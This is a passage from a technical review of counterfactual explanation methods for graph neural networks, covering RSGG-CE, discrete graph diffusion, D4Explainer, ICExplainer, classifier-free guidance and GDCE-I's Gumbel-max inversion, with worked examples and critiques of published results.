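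In another study, the graphs grew from 28 to 512 nodes but still had at most three cycles. The number of edits grew in proportion to the number of nodes, although the number of necessary edits did not. At the main experiment's rate of 11 edits per 28 nodes, a 512-node graph would receive about 200. This suggests that the sampler removes many edges unrelated to any cycle. When the number of cycles increased, the number of edits also rose roughly in proportion, and validity fell slightly.

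The clearest sign that the generator learns is that validity rose as the training set grew from 100 graphs to about 250, then levelled off at sizes up to 8,000. A sampler that ignored the generator's probabilities would not improve with more training graphs. Training is also fast, taking under 15 seconds per dataset in the 2026 tests by Villia and colleagues.

The classifier checks matter most when the input is a tree. A 28-node tree has 351 pairs of nodes with no edge between them. If no edge has been removed, joining any of these pairs creates a cycle, and the method stops as soon as it adds one such edge. The generator therefore only has to give some of these pairs a positive probability. If RSGG-CE changed the label of every tree, its overall validity of 88.5 per cent would mean it succeeded on about 77 per cent of the cyclic graphs, where the choice of edges matters more.

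RSGG-CE ran the classifier an average of 122 times per graph on Tree-Cycles and 795 times on the brain scans, whereas a graph whose label changed at the first check would need only one run. The experiments must have stopped the search earlier than the published procedure does. Under that procedure, each failure on the brain scans would test about 6,000 missing pairs, so a 40 per cent failure rate would bring the average to at least 2,400 runs. Villia and colleagues ran the sampler with 500 iterations.

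Repeated sampling can hide the difference between a good generator and random edge deletion. In the triangle example, the learned probabilities remove 0.85 edges per pass on average. Deleting each of the five edges with a 17 per cent chance removes the same average number without any learning.

| | Learned probabilities | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle breaks in one pass | 64% | 43% |
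| Cycle breaks within five passes | 99% | 94% |
| Successes that are connected trees one edit away | 71% | 57% |

After five passes, validity is nearly the same, but the learned probabilities still give a one-edit tree more often. A proper ablation would run this comparison on real data, with the same sampler and number of classifier calls for both.

The nearest published comparison is in *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability* (Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci, 2025), which tested RSGG-CE alongside iRand, a baseline that makes random edits. RSGG-CE had higher validity on all eight datasets. The gap was largest on BAShapes, at 100 per cent against 0, and on MSRC21, a set of graphs derived from images, at 91 per cent against 4. Validity was 40 per cent against 15 on BBBP, and 13 against 1 on AIDS. However, Prenkaj and colleagues limited iRand to light edits and did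 not match the two methods on the number of edits or classifier calls, so some of RSGG-CE's lead may come from changing more of each graph and trying more candidates.

On the brain scans, RSGG-CE also made far more edits than the random-flip heuristic from the first section, 235 compared with about ten. RSGG-CE lacks the heuristic's final clean-up step, so any edge it removes by accident stays removed.

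## How does a diffusion model learn to produce counterfactuals?

A diffusion model learns to undo accidental edits, which RSGG-CE cannot do. During training, random noise damages real graphs and a neural network learns to repair them. To generate a new graph, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A model for counterfactuals is also trained to repair the graph in a way that changes its label.

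### Why the noise should flip edges

Diffusion models for images usually add a random number drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to every pixel. According to *DeFoG* (2024), early diffusion models for graphs did the same to the adjacency matrix, treating its entries as continuous values.

Gaussian noise works badly for sparse graphs. If a graph has 25 nodes and 25 edges, 275 of its 300 pairs of nodes have no edge, so their entries are 0. The noise gives all 300 pairs a nonzero weight, so every node is joined to every other. *DiGress* (Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2022) points out that connectivity and the number of cycles are then no longer defined, which leaves the denoising network little structure to work from. *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces* (Haefeli, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) adds that the network wastes much of its capacity on learning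 to output values near 0 or 1.

Discrete diffusion adds and deletes whole edges instead of adding Gaussian noise, so every noisy version is still a graph. In a test by Haefeli and colleagues on graphs of 4 to 18 nodes, the discrete model reached its best quality with 48 denoising steps, while the Gaussian model was still worse after 1,024 steps.

### One edge over three steps

A transition matrix gives the probability that a pair of nodes changes state in one step. With "absent" as the first state and "present" as the second, it is

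$$Q_t=(1-\beta_t)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\beta_t\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the probability of a flip at step $t$. The first matrix leaves a pair as it is, and the second flips it. The noise acts on each pair independently.

Suppose an edge is present at the start and $\beta_t=0.1$ at every step. After one step, it is absent with a probability of 0.1. After two steps, the probability is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. After three, it is 0.244, because the edge must have flipped either once or three times:

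$$3\times0.1\times0.9^2+0.1^3=0.243+0.001=0.244.$$

A closed form gives the same result for any number of steps:

$$\bar\beta_t=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2\beta_i),$$

which here is $0.5-0.5\times0.8^3=0.244$. Training can therefore jump straight to any noise level without simulating the steps before it. As the steps continue, $\bar\beta_t$ approaches 0.5. At that point every pair is joined with a probability of one half, whatever the original graph looked like.

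Such a random graph is far from sparse. After three steps, the graph with 25 edges has lost about six and gained about 67, for a total of 86. At full noise it has about 150. Vignac and colleagues found that a model starting from this noise needs many steps to produce a sparse graph. Their alternative, marginal noise, redraws some pairs at each step and gives them edges at the rate found in the training data. If 25 of every 300 pairs have an edge, a redrawn pair gets one with a probability of 1/12, and the expected total stays at 25. This improved their results, but the counterfactual methods in this section use the simpler symmetric noise.

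### The denoising network and the reverse chain

The denoising network takes a noisy graph and its noise level, and outputs the probability that each pair of nodes had an edge in the clean graph. Training is therefore a yes-or-no classification of every pair. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes predicting the clean data as the dominant approach, though a network could instead predict the graph one step earlier. The noise never renumbers the nodes, so the model does not need the matching step that CLEAR requires.

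Generation runs the noise backwards in what is called a reverse chain. It starts from a random graph $A_T$ and repeatedly draws $A_{t-1}$ from $A_t$. If the clean graph $A_0$ were known, Bayes' rule would give the probabilities for this draw:

$$q(A_{t-1}\mid A_t,A_0)=q(A_t\mid A_{t-1})\,\frac{q(A_{t-1}\mid A_0)}{q(A_t\mid A_0)}.$$

Suppose the edge in the example is absent after three steps. If it was present in the clean graph, the probability that it was there after two steps is $0.1\times0.82/0.244=0.34$. If it was absent in the clean graph, the probability is $0.1\times0.18/0.756=0.02$. Because the clean graph is unknown, the model weights the two cases by the network's prediction. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the edge was present in the clean graph, the chain restores the edge at this step with probability $0.8\times0.34+0.2\times0.02=0.27$. If the edge stays absent,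 later steps may still restore it.

Haefeli and colleagues also use a simpler loop, which draws a complete clean graph from the network's predictions, adds slightly less noise to it than before, and repeats. In both versions, the network uses the edges drawn so far to make its next prediction. This can prevent the fault in CLEAR's four-node example, where independent draws often left node 4 with no edge or with several. Once one of node 4's edges is present, the network can lower the probability of the others.

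### D4Explainer: repairing the graph with a different label

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, train a denoising network to produce counterfactuals. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a noise level $\bar\beta_t$ between 0 and 0.5, and flip every pair of the input graph $G_0$ with that probability to get a noisy graph $G_t$.
2. Give the network the noisy adjacency matrix, the original node features and the noise level. The network outputs an edge probability for every pair.
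3. Draw a graph $\tilde G_0$ from these probabilities, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through the draw.
4. Run the classifier on $\tilde G_0$, compute the loss and update the network.

The network is a provably powerful graph network (PPGN), which stores numbers for each pair of nodes rather than for each node. Its layers multiply matrices of these numbers, so the prediction for one pair can depend on paths through any third node. The multiplication takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes.

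The loss is $\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{cf}}$, with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\mathbb E_{G_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-2\bar\beta_t+\frac1T\Big)\,\mathbb E_{G_t}\log p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cf}}=-\mathbb E\,\log\big(1-p_y(\tilde G_0)\big).$$

The first term, the distribution loss, is the cross-entropy between the input and the network's prediction of it, with a weight for each noise level. The second, the counterfactual loss, falls as the classifier's probability for the original label $y$ falls. Minimizing this second loss by gradient descent requires gradients through the classifier, as in CLEAR.

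Despite its name, the distribution loss compares each output only with the input it came from, so it doesn't reward resemblance to real graphs that have the new label. Any pressure towards realism is indirect. Because the network trains on many graphs, it tends to fill in parts hidden by noise with structures that are common in the data. A later review by Chen, Amara and colleagues, which shares two authors with the D4Explainer paper, classifies the method's constraint as one on the size of the change.

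The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.001 on Mutag to 0.1 on Tree-Cycles, and is 0.005 on BBBP. With the BBBP value, lowering the probability of the original label from 0.95 to 0.20 reduces the counterfactual loss by 2.77, or 0.014 after weighting. To delete an edge, the network might lower its predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.1, which raises the cross-entropy for that node pair by 2.20. If the loss averages over 300 pairs and the noise weight is 1, this adds 0.007 to the total loss. The change in label probability would then lower the total loss if it took one such edit, but raise it slightly if it took two. If the loss sums over the pairs, as the formula is written, even one edit would add far more than 0.014, so these values of $\alpha$ make sense only with an average.

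### The time weight favours light noise

The factor $1-2\bar\beta_t+1/T$ gives less weight to the harder denoising tasks at later steps, although Chen, Wu and colleagues write that it gives them priority. With $T=50$, the weight falls from 0.92 at a noise level of 0.05 to 0.52 at 0.25 and 0.12 at 0.45.

The papers that used this weight before and after D4Explainer describe it correctly. Haefeli and colleagues, who supplied this form of the loss, say the weight gives more importance to less noisy samples. Chen, He and colleagues, who reused it for ICExplainer, say the same. The weight goes back to *Unleashing Transformers* (2021), a paper on image generation, where it is $(T-t+1)/T$ and is meant to reduce the influence of difficult steps. This expression equals D4Explainer's weight when $\bar\beta_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 0.5.

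The mistake in the description matters because the counterfactual loss has no such weight, so changing the label counts almost eight times as much relative to reconstruction at a noise level of 0.45 as at 0.05. Training therefore strongly favors copying a lightly damaged graph and penalizes changes to a heavily damaged one much less.

### One repair, not a reverse chain

D4Explainer produces a counterfactual without running a reverse chain. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network once and draws the counterfactual directly from the predicted edge probabilities. The main text describes an iterative process of adding noise and removing edges, but the procedure in the appendix has no loop. At most, it averages the predictions from several noisy copies of the input.

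In this mode, D4Explainer is closer to a denoising autoencoder than to a full diffusion model. It is fast, taking about 0.03 seconds per graph on Mutag. But it draws all the edges independently and does not process the resulting graph further, so it is prone to the same fault as CLEAR. A chain of denoising steps would allow corrections, but it would need guidance to reach a different label while staying close to the input.

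The noise level also limits how closely the output can follow the input. At a level of 0.1, the graph with 25 edges keeps about 22 of them and gains about 28 false ones, so more than half of the edges the network receives are wrong. At 0.5, the noisy edges contain no information about the input, and only the node features can identify it. Sampling new noise can produce a different counterfactual, so a user can get several for one graph.

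D4Explainer does run a chain for a separate task: finding a graph that the classifier assigns to a given class with high probability. The chain starts from a random graph. Each step draws at least 20 candidates for the clean graph, keeps the one with the highest probability for that class and adds noise again. For six-node graphs on Mutag, the average probability rose from 0.52 with 10 steps to 0.83 with 100. This mode drops the counterfactual loss and takes no input graph, so its output shows what the classifier associates with a class rather than how to change a particular molecule.

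### The original results

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested D4Explainer on four node-classification and four graph-classification datasets. They measured validity at ten limits on the number of edits, from 0 to 30 per cent of the graph's edges, and computed the area under the curve. A larger area means a method changes more labels with fewer edits, and a perfect score is 1. Of these datasets, Cornell is a network of web pages, BA-3Motif has graphs that contain a house, a cycle or a grid, and Mutag is the mutagenicity dataset of 4,337 molecules. The last column gives the best result among seven factual explainers and random edits.

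| Dataset | D4Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.917 | 0.812 | 0.652 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.905 | 0.537 | 0.672 |
| Cornell | 0.623 | 0.328 | 0.233 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.912 | 0.302 | 0.474 |
| Mutag | 0.765 | 0.797 | 0.450 |
| BBBP | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.274 |
| NCI1 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.489 |

D4Explainer came first on seven of the eight datasets in 2023. On the molecular datasets, it was well ahead on BBBP, barely ahead on NCI1 and behind CF-GNNExplainer on Mutag.

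D4Explainer's largest lead was on BA-3Motif, where adding edges should help most. Deleting part of a house motif leaves a graph that has no complete motif and so belongs to none of the three classes. D4Explainer can add the missing edges of a different motif. In the examples Chen, Wu and colleagues show, it sometimes breaks the original motif and sometimes builds the one that defines another class, while CF-GNNExplainer only breaks motifs.

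The comparison cannot separate the benefit of diffusion from that of adding edges, because CF-GNNExplainer, the only baseline designed for counterfactuals, can only delete edges. Chen, Wu and colleagues did not include CLEAR, which can add edges and was already available.

The D4Explainer paper also measured stability by adding or deleting random edges before explaining a graph. On BBBP, D4Explainer selected the same important edges more consistently than any baseline. PGExplainer was about as stable as D4Explainer on Mutag, as was another factual method on NCI1.

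### Measuring the distance between two sets of graphs

To test whether counterfactuals are in-distribution, Chen, Wu and colleagues compare them as a group with the original test graphs, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets with distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E_{x,x'\sim p}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p,\,y\sim q}[k(x,y)],$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two graphs. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the average similarity between the sets. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

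The paper measures the similarity between two graphs using one of three statistics at a time. These are the nodes' degrees (numbers of connections), their clustering coefficients, and the spectrum, which is the set of eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph. The earth mover's distance $d$ between the two graphs' histograms of the statistic is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, counting how much has to move and how far. A Gaussian function converts this distance into a similarity, $k=e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$.

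For example, half the nodes in the path of four nodes have one connection and half have two. In the triangle with an extra node, a quarter have one, half have two and a quarter have three. Turning the first histogram into the second means moving a quarter of the nodes from one to two and another quarter from two to three, so $d=0.5$. With $\sigma=1$, the similarity is 0.88. If one set contained only such paths and the other only such triangles, the squared MMD would be $1+1-2\times0.88=0.24$.

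The next table adds up the distances for the three statistics, so lower is better.

| Dataset | D4Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-3Motif | 0.181 | 0.257 | 0.307 |
| Mutag | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.138 |
| BBBP | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| NCI1 | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.199 |

D4Explainer has the lowest total on three datasets and the second lowest on Mutag. But these scores are weak evidence that its molecules are realistic. The statistics ignore atom types, so a carbon and an oxygen could swap places and break the valence rules without changing any of the three histograms. Clustering is also not very informative for molecules, which rarely contain triangles, and several methods score 0.0000 on it.

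Another problem is that the test compares the counterfactuals with the original graphs of every class, so a method that returned all its inputs unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. A low MMD therefore partly reflects small edits, and it does not measure whether a counterfactual resembles real graphs with its new label. Measuring that would require comparing the counterfactuals with graphs of the target class alone.

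### ICExplainer: a summary of the input as a guide

Chen, He and colleagues presented ICExplainer at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They argue that CLEAR and D4Explainer do not always capture the distribution of graphs in a dataset, because those graphs can be very diverse. Their method combines D4Explainer's denoising with an encoder like that of a variational autoencoder.

The encoder turns the clean input into a latent code $Z$ and trains on the usual lower bound, $\mathcal L_{\text{inf}}$, with the input's adjacency matrix as the reconstruction target. The denoising network then receives $Z$ together with the noisy graph and the noise level, so it predicts $p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t,Z)$. The paper calls $Z$ a semantic prior, but $Z$ is computed from the graph being explained, so it also gives the network a summary of that graph from before noise was added. Even at full noise, when D4Explainer's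 network can use only the node features, ICExplainer's network still has information about the original edges.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\mathcal L_{\text{inf}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$ is D4Explainer's distribution loss with $Z$ as an extra input. $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for the desired label, which for two classes equals D4Explainer's counterfactual loss. The plus sign before $\mathcal L_{\text{inf}}$ must be a misprint, because training should raise the lower bound, and minimising this sum would lower it.

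Chen, He and colleagues also give a formula for a reverse chain but, as in D4Explainer, they sample the counterfactual in a single draw from the predicted edge probabilities.

Each method was run five times on four datasets. One baseline, ProxyExplainer, comes from *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. This factual method replaces an explanatory subgraph with a similar graph from the training distribution before running the classifier. Each cell of the table gives validity, the share of edges changed and the total MMD.

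| Dataset | ICExplainer | D4Explainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 97.5%, 6.7%, 0.084 | 90.5%, 10.7%, 0.140 | 62.8%, 12.7%, 0.145 |
| Tree-Grid | 93.5%, 8.1%, 0.161 | 88.3%, 27.3%, 0.218 | 79.5%, 20.3%, 0.349 |
| BA-2Motifs | 93.7%, 10.7%, 0.081 | 78.9%, 20.0%, 0.101 | 57.5%, 9.6%, 0.100 |
| MUTAG | 84.3%, 4.9%, 0.163 | 68.4%, 10.4%, 0.231 | 37.0%, 8.7%, 0.168 |

ICExplainer had the highest validity on all four datasets and changed between a third and two thirds as many edges as D4Explainer. On MUTAG, it made about one edit for every 20 bonds. CF² had the second-highest validity there, at 76.0 per cent, but it changed 45.9 per cent of the edges. ICExplainer also had the largest probability drop on the three datasets for which the paper reports it, although its lead over CF² on MUTAG was only 0.630 to 0.617.

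The smaller edits probably account for much of the improvement in MMD, since a graph with fewer changes stays closer to the original. On BA-2Motifs, though, ProxyExplainer changed slightly fewer edges but had a larger total distance, which is some evidence of a benefit beyond smaller edits. On MUTAG, the gap between the two methods' distances is too small to mean much.

The total can also hide large differences between the three statistics. On MUTAG, PGExplainer had the smallest degree distance, at 0.0025, but its spectral distance of 1.074 gave it by far the worst total. On Tree-Cycles, ICExplainer had the best total but the worst clustering distance, which suggests some of its added edges create triangles that are rare in the original graphs.

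In ICExplainer's ablations, a small $Z$ was usually sufficient, and a larger one sometimes made the results worse. Replacing the GCN encoder with other graph networks lowered validity on MUTAG from 84.3 to between 78.2 and 82.0 per cent. Giving the prediction loss more weight raised validity on Tree-Cycles, as expected, but too much weight reduced it on BA-2Motifs. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the network then alters graphs so heavily that they leave the training distribution, where the classifier's response is harder to predict.

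These experiments do not remove $Z$ altogether, so the nearest test of its contribution is the comparison with D4Explainer, which has almost the same noise, network and losses but no $Z$. Edits are consistently fewer with $Z$, as one would expect if it mainly helps the network retain information about the input.

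## How can a diffusion model be steered to edit one given graph?

D4Explainer and ICExplainer generate the whole counterfactual in one step. Generating it through a reverse chain instead requires guidance, which steers every step towards the new label, and a way to stay close to the input graph.

### Classifier-free guidance

Early guided diffusion models took this push from the gradient of a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that the classifier has to work on noisy examples, so a ready-made one usually won't do, and that following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack. Ninniri, Podda and Bacciu (2023), in *Classifier-free graph diffusion for molecular property targeting*, add that when the graphs are molecules, most of the noisy ones in the chain break the rules of chemistry, so they have no chemical properties to predict.

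Classifier-free guidance trains a single denoising network to work both with and without a label. The network usually receives the label $y$ along with the noisy graph $G_t$, but in a random share of cases, such as 10 per cent, a placeholder takes the label's place. FreeGress, the method of Ninniri and colleagues, then combines the network's two predictions for each atom and each pair of atoms:

$$\tilde p(x)=p(x\mid G_t)+s\,\big[p(x\mid G_t,y)-p(x\mid G_t)\big].$$

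Here $x$ is a possible type in the clean graph, such as carbon for an atom or "no bond" for a pair of atoms. The guidance scale $s$ sets how strongly the label steers the prediction. At $s=0$ the label has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula returns the prediction with the label, and values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect.

Suppose the network gives an atom the probabilities 0.7 for carbon, 0.2 for nitrogen and 0.1 for oxygen without the label, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with it. At $s=3$, the guided probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the atom will probably become nitrogen. At $s=5$, carbon would get −0.3, so a program must set negative values to zero and rescale the rest. A second version of the formula avoids negative values by combining the logarithms of the probabilities, and at $s=3$ it gives 0.13, 0.82 and 0.05.

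Ninniri and colleagues tested FreeGress on ZINC-250k, a collection of drug-like molecules, by having it generate molecules with a given logP. LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much better a compound dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The generated molecules' logP differed from the target by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.74 for the best version of DiGress, which uses gradient guidance.

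### How the generator comes to imitate the classifier

If the labels in the training data come from the classifier $f$, the generator learns what graphs with each of $f$'s labels look like. Bayes' rule turns this knowledge into an imitation of $f$:

$$p(y\mid G)=\frac{p(G\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(G)}.$$

For example, $f$ might label half of the training molecules as mutagens. If a nitro group appears in 20 per cent of all the molecules and 38 per cent of those labelled as mutagens, then $f$ labels $0.38\times0.5/0.2=95$ per cent of the molecules with a nitro group as mutagens. A generator that learns how common the group is in each class therefore also learns how $f$ classifies molecules that contain it.

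Ho and Salimans call this an implicit classifier. In the logarithmic version of the formula, guidance multiplies each type's unlabelled probability by the $s$-th power of the implicit classifier's probability for the label. In the example above, nitrogen makes the label twice as likely, so at $s=3$ its weight increases eightfold.

The generator may imitate $f$ poorly. Ho and Salimans warn that a classifier derived from a generative model can perform badly, and that the guided predictions of real networks need not match any classifier. The generator also learns $f$'s behaviour only on graphs like those in the training set, so it has no examples from which to learn whether $f$ responds strangely to unusual graphs.

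It also matters whether the generator receives the true labels or the labels $f$ predicts. With the true labels, it would learn what makes a molecule mutagenic rather than what makes $f$ predict that it is. In the Mutagenicity experiments below, the main classifier's predictions differ from the true labels for 19 per cent of test molecules.

### Adding noise part of the way

Guidance alone produces a graph with the desired label but no relation to the input. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) therefore starts the reverse chain from a noised copy of the input instead of from pure noise. The method, GDCE, adds $\tau$ steps of noise to the graph, then removes them with guidance towards the new label. A larger $\tau$ gives the model more freedom to change the graph, so less of the original survives.

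The first test used eight-node planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. The condition was the number of edges. The task was to produce a connected planar graph with one edge fewer than the input, which can usually be done by deleting a single edge.

| Noise steps $\tau$ | Connected and planar | Of these, correct number of edges | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 1.00 |
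| 5 | 55% | 67% | 2.54 |
| 10 | 87% | 96% | 2.43 |
| 50 | 91% | 100% | 1.57 |
| 100 | 89% | 100% | 2.13 |
| 200 | 79% | 100% | 3.95 |
| FreeGress, from pure noise | 78% | 100% | 4.13 |

A medium noise level gave the best results. One step of noise mostly failed, probably because no later steps could repair a bad edit. With 200 steps, the output was almost as far from the input as a graph generated from pure noise.

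The second test used molecules from ZINC-250k whose logP lay outside 1.7 to 3.8, the desirable range for drugs. GDCE produced ten candidates for each of 200 molecules. In the table, similarity is Tanimoto similarity to the input, and the fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Noise steps $\tau$ | Valid molecules | Of these, logP in range | Valid and in range | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
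| 10 | 59% | 32% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 40% | 41% | 16% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 16% | 50% | 8% | 0.28 |
| FreeGress, from pure noise | 71% | 55% | 39% | 0.04 |

Bechtoldt and Bender conclude that more noise makes the method better at changing logP, but this holds only among the valid molecules. As noise increases, the share of all outputs that succeed falls from 19 to 8 per cent. Surprisingly, starting from a partly noised molecule gives far fewer valid results than starting from pure noise, possibly because what remains of the molecule conflicts with the new condition.

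Although the paper presents logP as a continuous property, the model learned only whether logP was inside or outside the range, so this was effectively a two-class task. Neither experiment explains a trained classifier, because a program can compute both the number of edges and logP directly from the graph. In the version published in April 2026, Bechtoldt and Bender note that the condition can also be a classifier's label.

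### GDCE-I: replaying the same noise

GDCE draws new random numbers at every denoising step, so it may change parts of the graph that have nothing to do with the label. Image editing has the same problem. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023) work out which random numbers would make the model reproduce a given image, a step called inversion. They then run the model again with the same numbers and a different text prompt, which can turn a cat into a dog while keeping the layout of the picture.

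Their method relies on Gaussian noise, which a program can recover by subtraction. An atom type is a choice from a list, so GDCE-I, the 2026 extension of GDCE, uses the Gumbel-max rule instead. For each type $k$, the rule draws a random number $g_k=-\log(-\log u_k)$, where $u_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and selects

$$\arg\max_k\ (\log p_k+g_k).$$

The rule selects each type with exactly its probability $p_k$. It separates the random noise from the probabilities, which depend on the label, so the method can keep the noise and change only the probabilities.

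Suppose the recorded noise for an atom is 0.5 for carbon, 0.3 for nitrogen and −0.2 for oxygen. The table shows what happens as guidance shifts the probabilities.

| Probabilities (C, N, O) | Carbon's total | Nitrogen's total | Oxygen's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | −1.31 | −2.50 | Carbon |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.19 | −0.62 | −2.50 | Carbon |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −2.50 | Nitrogen |

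The second row would give nitrogen 40 per cent of the time if the noise were drawn again. With the recorded noise it always gives carbon. It would give nitrogen only if nitrogen's probability exceeded 0.495, so small shifts in probability do not change the atom.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove a general form of this property: with the noise fixed, a result can switch to another type only if the ratio of that type's probability to the original type's has increased. Between the first and third rows, nitrogen's probability triples while carbon's falls by more than half, so carbon can switch to nitrogen. The paper also shows that other sampling rules can have the same probabilities but give different results when the probabilities change, and that no data can establish which rule is right. Gumbel noise is therefore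 a convention that favours keeping the original result. The guarantee also applies only to each step separately, because once one atom has changed, the network reads a different graph and may change its predictions for other atoms.

GDCE-I applies the rule to a whole graph in four stages:

1. Add noise to the input $G$ one step at a time and save every version, $\hat G^0=G,\hat G^1,\dots,\hat G^T$. This is the reference trajectory.
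2. Go back through the trajectory. At each step, compute the guided probabilities under the original label, and construct noise that makes the Gumbel-max rule select the saved types.
3. Start from $\hat G^\tau$ and denoise it under the new label with the noise from stage 2.
4. Run $f$ on the result. If the label has not changed, repeat stage 3 with a larger $\tau$. Return the first graph that has the new label.

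The second stage cannot simply draw noise and hope that it selects the right type. GDCE-I first draws the winning total $M$ from the Gumbel distribution and assigns it to the saved type. It then draws a Gumbel number $\gamma_k$ for each other type and sets that type's total to

$$\phi_k=-\log\big(e^{-(\log p_k+\gamma_k)}+e^{-M}\big),$$

which is always below $M$. Subtracting $\log p_k$ from each total leaves the noise.

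For example, the model might give probabilities of 0.7 for carbon, 0.2 for nitrogen and 0.1 for oxygen to an atom that is nitrogen in the saved graph. If $M=0.4$ and the draws for carbon and oxygen are 0.6 and 0.1, the totals are −0.37 for carbon, 0.40 for nitrogen and −2.27 for oxygen. The recorded noise is then −0.02 for carbon, 2.01 for nitrogen and 0.03 for oxygen. Nitrogen's noise is large because its probability was low. To turn this atom into carbon, the new label would have to make carbon more than 7.6 times as probable as nitrogen.

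If the label stays the same, each step of the replay uses the same graph, probabilities and noise as the recording, so the chain returns the input exactly. GDCE and CGCF cannot guarantee exact reconstruction, so some of their edits may be reconstruction errors.

The central idea of the inversion scheme is older than Bechtoldt and Bender's paper, which describes the scheme as novel. He, Han and colleagues (2024) had already used the Gumbel-max rule in *DICE* to invert discrete diffusion models for images and text. DICE records the difference between the model's prediction and the saved state, then adds it back with an adjustable weight and some new noise. GDCE-I, which does not cite DICE, applies inversion to graphs and constructs the noise differently.

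### How much does the inversion add?

Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with two simpler versions on Mutagenicity, using five runs of 100 molecules. All three used the same trained model, a guidance scale of 3 and the same search over $\tau$. One simpler version drew new noise at every step, as GDCE does, and the other, called "naive", reused recorded noise that had not been fitted to the reverse chain. Surrogate agreement is the share of flips that carry over to a second classifier, and edge sparsity is sparsity counted over edges alone.

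| | New noise | Naive inversion | GDCE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.970 |
| Surrogate agreement | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Share of inputs that flip both classifiers | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| Edge sparsity | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.657 |
| Share of atom types unchanged | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| Share of inputs with a flip and a valid molecule | 0.804 | 0.832 | 0.816 |
| Median $\tau$ | 11 | 36 | 51 |

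The inversion adds little. It is meant to preserve the input, but GDCE-I changed slightly more edges and atoms than the version with new noise. The only clear gain was in surrogate agreement, which rose by 3.7 percentage points, though the standard deviation between runs was almost 3 points.

Some of that gain may come from excluding the inputs on which GDCE-I failed. With new noise, the edits flipped both classifiers for 87.6 of every 100 inputs. If that version had also failed on three of every 100, all of them inputs whose edits did not flip the second classifier, its agreement would have been $87.6/97=90.3$ per cent. This would account for 2.7 of the 3.7 points without any improvement in the edits.

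The search over $\tau$ explains why preserving the input doesn't lead to smaller edits. At any given noise level, GDCE-I makes smaller edits than the other versions. But at low levels it reproduces the input almost exactly, so the label doesn't change and the search moves on to higher levels, where the edits are larger. The version that draws new noise also gets another random attempt at each level, which helps it find a flip early. Bechtoldt and Bender call the choice "a trade-off rather than a ranking".

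The strength of the guidance has a much larger effect, as their test of GDCE-I at three scales shows.

| Guidance scale | Validity | Surrogate agreement | Edge sparsity | Flip and valid molecule | Median $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.944 | 0.606 | 0.630 | 86 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.657 | 0.816 | 51 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.896 | 0.726 | 0.774 | 25 |

Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 3 increased validity by 23 points. Stronger guidance also led to smaller edits, because the label flipped at a lower noise level. But fewer of the flips carried over to the second classifier, and at a scale of 5 fewer of the molecules were valid. No experiment removes the search over $\tau$, so its contribution is unknown.

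The way GDCE-I creates its reference trajectory may limit what its inversion can do. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that noise resembling that of ordinary generation did not preserve an image's structure when the prompt changed. They therefore made each noisy version directly from the original image, independently of the others, so that the recorded noise carried more information about the image. DICE, by He and colleagues, does the same for multinomial diffusion, the type closest to GDCE-I's. GDCE-I adds noise step by step, so its recorded noise should resemble that of ordinary generation. Independent noisy versions might work better for graphs too, but Bechtoldt and Bender did not test them.

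### Changing atoms instead of bonds

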